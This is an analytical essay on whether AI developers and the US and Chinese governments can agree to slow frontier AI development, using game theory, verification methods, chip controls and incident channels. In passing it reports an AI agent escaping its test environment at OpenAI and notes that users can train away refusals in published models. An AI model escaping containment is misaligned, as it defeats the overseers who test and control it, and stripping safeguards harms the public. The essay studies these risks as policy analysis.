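Anthropic and OpenAI may find it easier than most rivals to agree on a common pace, because they are so close. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives both companies' best models the same score, 174, and puts their annual revenue at about $81 billion and $70 billion. Neither would give up much by accepting equality with the other. Google might join them on similar terms, but Meta and SpaceX would have to accept third place or worse. However, the scores only cover models on sale. If one company had a much stronger internal model, it would know that a seemingly equal freeze was unequal, while its rival could only suspect it.

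Safety gates, which let each developer go ahead when its own safeguards are ready, would probably not end the disagreement over pace. Someone has to write the test for readiness, and the company with the strongest safety research would probably pass first. That may be good for the public, but the company's rivals are still likely to see the gate as a way of holding them back.

### Seeing a breach, and punishing it

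In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that restraint on methods is much harder than restraint on chips, because outsiders can see a data centre but not an idea. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he writes there only for himself. Restraint also gets harder over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a developer breaking an agreement would need only an eighth as much after three years, and could hide it more easily.

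A waiting period is also hard to check, because an inspector would have to judge what people were using the model for, which takes far more access than counting chips. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff are not allowed to use the new model to improve its successors. They might still use it to find security flaws or answer questions, and a good answer about one training run can help with the next.

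Embedded evaluators would have that access, but Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and technology, doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that they would stay independent. Karpf argues that if the companies pay them like engineers, they will depend on the companies' money, and if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the companies. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

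If evaluators catch a company cheating, its rivals can currently complain or start racing again. Racing would punish the cheat but also bring back the danger for everyone, so the threat isn't very believable. Small breaches are also hard to punish. If a developer promises to wait 60 days but waits 45 because a rival is about to release something, few companies would abandon the whole arrangement over it, and the next developer may wait 30. Only a government can readily impose a penalty in proportion to the offence, which is a good reason for Amodei to ask for legislation. His plan would also leave companies liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules.

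### Companies that catch up

When leading developers slow down, others can catch up, which limits how much extra time a slowdown can provide. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while a follower continues at full speed. The follower gains half a month every month, so it catches up after a year. In that year the leaders do only six months' worth of work, a delay of six months. If they drop to a quarter of their former speed instead, the follower catches up after eight months. The leaders do two months' worth of work in that time, so the delay is again six months. However much the leaders slow down, the delay by the time the follower catches up equals their original lead.

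The best downloadable models are only some months behind the leaders' models, so the leaders probably can't gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for by slowing down on their own, unless their followers slow down too. The followers might slow down, because they learn a good deal from the leaders' published methods and finished models. Each company that catches up is another that must agree to a common pace.

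### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) identified five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate, years before anyone proposed a common pace for frontier AI development. Each factor corresponds to a number in the earlier stag hunt, with "slowing down" in place of "telling".

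| Factor | What it means | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A developer expects its rivals to slow down too | The probability *p* |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all slow down | 4 each |
| Low exposure | A developer that slows down alone loses little | It gets 0 |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by racing while others slow down | It gets 3 |
| Shared downside | All do badly if nobody slows down | 2 each |

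Developers have limited trust in one another. The record of past promises is poor, and Anthropic has adopted a much shorter waiting period than the one it recommends to others. However, the two companies have now exchanged loss curves, and Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. That position closely resembles a player's in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the others do.

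The shared benefit of extra time has become easier to believe in, because Anthropic has shown some of what a developer can do with it. Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But fixing security flaws is routine work, and nobody knows whether a few more months would do as much for alignment, where researchers are less sure what to fix.

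Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced its six-week delay. It was very well placed to wait, having just raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One morning's trading is also weak evidence of how a delay affects a company, and six weeks is short. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, came "at a real competitive cost". Rich companies seem able to withstand short delays, but nobody has tried a long one.

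Of the conditions for agreement, developers are furthest from meeting low advantage, because a company can gain a lot by moving faster than its rivals. When two companies are closely matched, even a small lead can win many customers. Parekh estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy $895 billion of computing power and OpenAI $750 billion. Each commitment equals about eleven years of the company's revenue at present rates, so both need to grow very fast to pay for it. Using AI to do AI research adds to the temptation to move faster. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so a company that keeps using its newest model while a rival waits could get far ahead.

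Many of the people in charge now believe that developers share the risks. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the July break-in had happened to it. But he conceded that the break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and investors who look at past losses will find few.

With the numbers in the table, slowing down is a developer's better choice only if the chance that its rival will slow down too is above two-thirds. If slowing down alone is worth 1 instead of 0, as Anthropic's experience might suggest, the chance only has to be above half. If mutual racing is also worth only 1, because it is so dangerous, any chance above zero is enough. But a developer that expects automated research to bring a decisive lead may value racing against a slower rival at 5 instead of 3. It then faces a prisoner's dilemma again, and the changes to the other two payoffs don't help.

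### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people assume too quickly that developers can't agree to slow down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she listed technologies that people have held back from despite their apparent value, such as human cloning and geoengineering. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay for *Time*, she compared developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. Someone who runs may arrive first, but may also drown everyone, including themselves. Unlike in an ordinary arms race, where each side can at least win by racing, even a selfish person on the ice may do best to walk.

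We can use invented numbers to see when she is right. Suppose arriving first is worth 100 to you, arriving second 40, and falling in 0. If both people walk, the ice holds and each has an even chance of arriving first, so walking is worth 70 on average. If only one person runs, the runner always arrives first, provided the ice holds.

| Chance that the ice breaks | If the other walks | If the other runs | Result |
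|---|---|---|---|
| 10% with one runner, 20% with two | Run (90, against 70 for walking) | Run (56, against 36) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% with one, 50% with two | Walk (70, against 60 for running) | Run (35, against 24) | Stag hunt |
| 40% with one, 70% with two | Walk (70, against 60) | Walk (24, against 21) | Both walk |

Grace argues that people should work out which row developers are in before concluding that racing is inevitable, so she doesn't need to show that they are in the bottom row.

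Many people at the companies expect rivals to continue regardless. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the employees' statement, described a "deadly race" in which no individual actor is willing to stop alone. Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, wrote that pushing ahead is by default in the interest of individual companies and countries. Joining a race that might kill even the winner can be in a developer's interest because one more competitor adds little to the risk when several are already racing. If four rivals are racing and the probability of a fatal outcome is 60%, a fifth who raises it to 62% gives up very little safety for a chance of finishing first.

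Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers can choose to go more slowly. Leicht adds that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

Carlsmith distinguishes wanting to slow AI development today from being able to. He thinks the case for developing that ability, which he calls "building the brakes," is quite strong even for people who doubt they will need it. He also takes seriously the risk that restraint could concentrate power in whoever controls the brakes, or cause a political backlash with no gain in safety. These objections give developers who doubt the value of slowing down a respectable reason to continue, though they apply less to short, reversible measures such as a waiting period than to an international body with authority over all AI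 development.

My reading of the evidence would be the middle row for short delays and the top one for long delays.

A rich company loses little by being the first to pause for six weeks, so good evidence that others will follow may be enough to persuade it. A company that pauses for a year while automated research speeds up could permanently lose its position, and no reassurance would remove the temptation to race ahead.

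### Should the leader set the pace?

Karpf objects to who is making these proposals. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere and that competition is producing a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for slower development, and wasn't worried enough to delay its share sale. A rule that requires every developer to do what Anthropic already does would burden Anthropic least. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it, and he wants governments to enforce rules that the industry hasn't written.

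Amodei bases his case for going first on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. On this view, one company can change what its rivals want without any agreement, which would avoid most of the obstacles to a common pace.

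There is some evidence for this. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and later that month the White House Accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. But the July break-in had already put every developer under pressure, so the Accord might have looked much the same without Anthropic's example. Recruits also have a reason to praise whatever their new employer is proud of.

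Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If the best practices are still inadequate, as he believes, the first race does not justify the second. Amodei says the approach also works, though less effectively, for a company that isn't ahead, which weakens the argument for leading.

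Karpf's description of Amodei as a believer in self-regulation fits the November essay less well than the September one. Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and he would let states pass stricter laws. Karpf's prediction about revisions has been more accurate, given Anthropic's 14-day wait, though the company says it may lengthen the wait over time.

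## What changes when the developers are in rival countries?

If every American developer slowed down, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France could carry on. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, and their makers publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run or alter them. A slowdown by American companies alone would gain time, but how much would depend on foreign companies that had not agreed to slow down.

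If the leaders slow down and the followers don't, the frontier is delayed by the length of the leaders' present lead. But Chinese developers might slow down without intending to, because they learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. Suppose half of their speed depends on this. When the leaders drop to half speed, the followers drop to three-quarters, and a six-month lead lasts 24 months instead of 12. The leaders do 12 months' work in those 24 months, so the frontier is delayed by a year instead of six months. In general, the delay is the lead divided by the share of the followers' speed that doesn't depend on the leaders, a share nobody has measured.

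The size of the lead is uncertain too. Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), thinks it has almost vanished. He cites a ranking in Stanford's 2026 AI Index in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a ByteDance model scored 1,464, so people would prefer Claude's answer about 55% of the time. But such votes are weak evidence of whether a model can run a research project for a day. Anthropic has also released stronger models since, and the ranking leaves out internal models.

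### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing weights affects safeguards more than speed. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this, and users can easily train away the refusals. Suppose four developers keep their models from helping anyone make a pathogen, and a fifth publishes the weights of an equally capable model. An attacker will use the fifth model. Protection against misuse is then a weakest-link good, and the four careful developers can provide it only until somebody publishes a model as capable as theirs.

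Restraint on speed is a little different because it may work for a while without Chinese help. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved a model more powerful than anything OpenAI had released. If such dangers appear first at the frontier, the companies there can reduce them by slowing down, but only until others catch up.

They might lose customers sooner than that. In September 2025, according to Wang, American models handled 76% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. A year later, Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, so the wider market has probably moved less.

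Some people in China think open weights contribute to safety. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued at a discussion in Paris in February 2025 that openness makes it easier to find and fix problems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs an international report on AI safety, replied that it also helps criminals, though he agreed that researchers could spot problems more easily in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. Both points seem right, and Hugging Face relied on a downloadable Chinese model to investigate the July attack. But once somebody finds a flaw, OpenAI can fix ChatGPT for every user at once, whereas a flaw in a published model stays in every copy that people have already downloaded.

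### What the two governments have put in writing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Officials had met on the subject in Geneva two years earlier, under President Biden. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system through which the two countries would notify each other about AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026).

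China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement is odd because the AI dialogue could suffer if the trade truce breaks down, yet it doesn't cover the main trade dispute about AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks.

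At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly the same. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their accounts differed much more.

| | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| **September: dialogue** | On "super intelligence", next round by November | On AI, next round in November |
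| **September: incident channel** | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| **November: guardrails** | Trump said both leaders saw a need for some | No mention |
| **November: military decisions** | Bessent said both leaders want people always involved | Only that AI in general should stay under human control |

The Chinese side of the November rows comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In its only sentence on AI, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks. Xinhua's longer account in Chinese adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

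The American and Chinese governments even use different terms for the subject. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's own text uses "AI". Most people outside the Trump administration take "super intelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a "super intelligence incident" includes a chatbot's mistake.

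Trump called the guardrails "joint" and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum", but nobody has published a list of them. The agreement on military decisions is just as vague. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the meeting. A week later neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was much narrower, but both governments wrote it into their accounts of the meeting, so each could quote it to the other.

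### Has anyone used the incident channel?

There is no public sign that the channel is working yet or that either government has used it. On 3 October, a week after the joint announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as a future U.S. proposal. Bessent spoke of it as a plan on 10 November, and two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing it. They could have exchanged a warning secretly through some other route.

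On 18 September, CNN had reported the kind of accident that makes such a channel attractive. According to Wang's retelling, American military analysts used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it didn't know about the incident. Wang suspects that the story led to the agreement, because the talks in Manhattan began two days after it appeared. But neither government has linked the story to the agreement, and the two governments had already agreed in May to talk.

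The channel probably wouldn't have helped in this case, because to use it, the United States would have had to tell China that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Wang says the two sides haven't settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and that China doesn't want one side alone to define that.

According to Mengesha, countries prepared for other kinds of emergency by establishing a duty to notify, a shared vocabulary and a standing place to meet. For example, governments rate nuclear accidents on a common scale so that they needn't argue about what "serious" means during an accident. For AI emergencies, the United States and China have the beginnings of a place to meet, but they have published neither a duty to notify nor a common scale.

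A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis forces them to use the hotline. Regular talks would probably do more than better equipment to get calls answered.

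The talks may also reveal information that one side wants to keep from the other. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese negotiators who know this have a good reason to say less. The same trade-off between transparency and security has often prevented arms control.

### Chips as a brake and as a grievance

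A new American chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, so they could use them without importing them.

If losing this access cut every follower to half speed, the leaders could also drop to half speed and keep their whole lead. This is the best argument for combining restraint with export controls. Amodei made a version of it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), arguing that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. But the rule may slow Chinese developers by much less than half. It also sends customers to Chinese chip makers, so its effect may fade.

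A country with a longer lead has less to lose by slowing AI development, but it may still choose not to. The American government isn't using the extra time to slow down. The Associated Press reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks it would help China catch up.

The controls also give China no reason to slow down. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked partly because a country could escape them by joining. Suppose China would lose 7 units of benefit by slowing down and gain 10 from access to the best chips. If the United States offered the chips in return for a slowdown it could verify, China would come out 3 ahead by accepting. Under the present rule, China is denied the chips whether or not it slows down, so it does better by carrying on. The offer would be risky for the United States, though, because China could take the chips and later use them to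 break the agreement, a problem the ozone treaty did not have with refrigerators.

China's government objects to the whole approach. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes both "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. Xi was gentler in Washington, where he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also said that people must keep AI under control. A country that is behind and short of chips would favour sharing anyway, so China's argument is partly self-interested, as is the American one.

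CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs as one of several tests of the two countries' fragile détente. The presidents still met, so the curbs may have damaged trust, but not enough to end the talks.

### The dispute over copying

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to reply in the same way, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies commonly distill their own models, but American developers forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

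In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A memo by the White House science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Wang notes that China answered the accusation and attended the talks anyway. China's offer to draw on each other's strengths can also be read as a reply, since it treats learning from a rival as normal. Others point out that American developers trained their models on books and websites without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

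Distillation matters for coordination whoever is right about the ethics. It shortens the leading developers' lead, which reduces the time they could spend on safety. A copied model may also have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But a developer that tries to prevent distillation by blocking large numbers of suspicious questions from China will also block some Chinese researchers who want to test whether its model is dangerous.

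### What each side could check

An agreement between the two countries would need verification, and the parts of AI development differ greatly in how visible they are.

| What an agreement might limit | Could a foreign government check it now? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Yes, from satellite images and power supplies | What the chips inside are doing |
| Stocks of chips | Roughly, from sales and factory output | Smuggled chips, and many Chinese-made ones |
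| Released models | Yes, by testing them | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Algorithms | No | Nearly everything |
| Internal models | Not without the developer's consent | Nearly everything, unless an employee talks |

Whether satellites can detect a data centre depends on its size. A hundred thousand advanced chips need about 150 megawatts, including cooling, which is roughly as much as a small city uses. A thousand chips need about 1.5 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary commercial building, where satellites would probably miss them.

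Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. They worry that two governments could each conclude that they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

Released models are easier to examine, but the two countries don't have equal access to each other's. American researchers can download the best Chinese models and examine their inner workings, while Chinese researchers can only query the best American ones, if they can get access at all. China would therefore reveal less than it seems to by accepting a rule on released models, because it already publishes so much, while American developers would have to give more access than they do now.

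*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Roughly, the monitoring devices could sit on the cables between chips and record a kind of fingerprint of the traffic, while the developer declares what the chips did. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen segments of the work in a sealed facility that both sides trust, and see whether the fingerprints match. This would let them check the declaration without removing the model from the facility.

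Random checks work well because a cheat can't know which segments inspectors will pick. If 1% of the segments come from secret work, inspectors who check 300 of them have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checks cover only chips with a device attached, so inspectors would still have to find any hidden chips. Baker and colleagues add that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. An agreement signed now would have to rely on satellites, spies, chip records and tests of released models.

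### How many countries would it take?

A group of countries could start without China and hope to grow. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply nearly all the machines, memory and manufacturing behind the most advanced chips. Together their governments could deny outsiders something valuable, which the AI companies can't do. If they offered chips to any country that accepted inspections, each new member would leave outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, much as happened with the ozone treaty. The weakness, as already described, is that China would be joining a group that first formed against it.

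So far, countries' participation in joint statements on AI has neither grown nor shrunk steadily. The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* how the Trump administration has since become more willing to discuss risks with China in private than in public.

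Rendall and colleagues think the United States has more to gain from cooperation than from a race. In their view, China doesn't yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, so the United States could provoke the competition it fears by racing. That is plausible, but it's hard to know whether a government doesn't want to race or just lacks the chips. American hawks and Chinese officials can each cite the other side's behaviour as proof that they have no choice but to race.

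Chinese scientists have gone further than their government has in its short statements. In July 2025, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in a statement in Shanghai. They asked governments to agree on red lines that AI systems must not cross. They also asked national safety authorities to share information about risks and develop common ways to verify compliance. Scientists don't set policy in either country, though they would probably have to design the compliance checks.

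*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a binding treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap the size of training runs, track chips and ban some research, including work that would make cheating easier to hide. The researchers accept that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. The two governments haven't agreed on common terminology for AI and are far from inspecting each other's data centres.

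The United States and China are closer to agreeing on tests. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release. The governments also plan to exchange testing practices. A shared test, or a shared scale for rating incidents, is a common standard good, so neither country would have much reason to cheat on it. They could start on both without settling the dispute over chips or slowing down.
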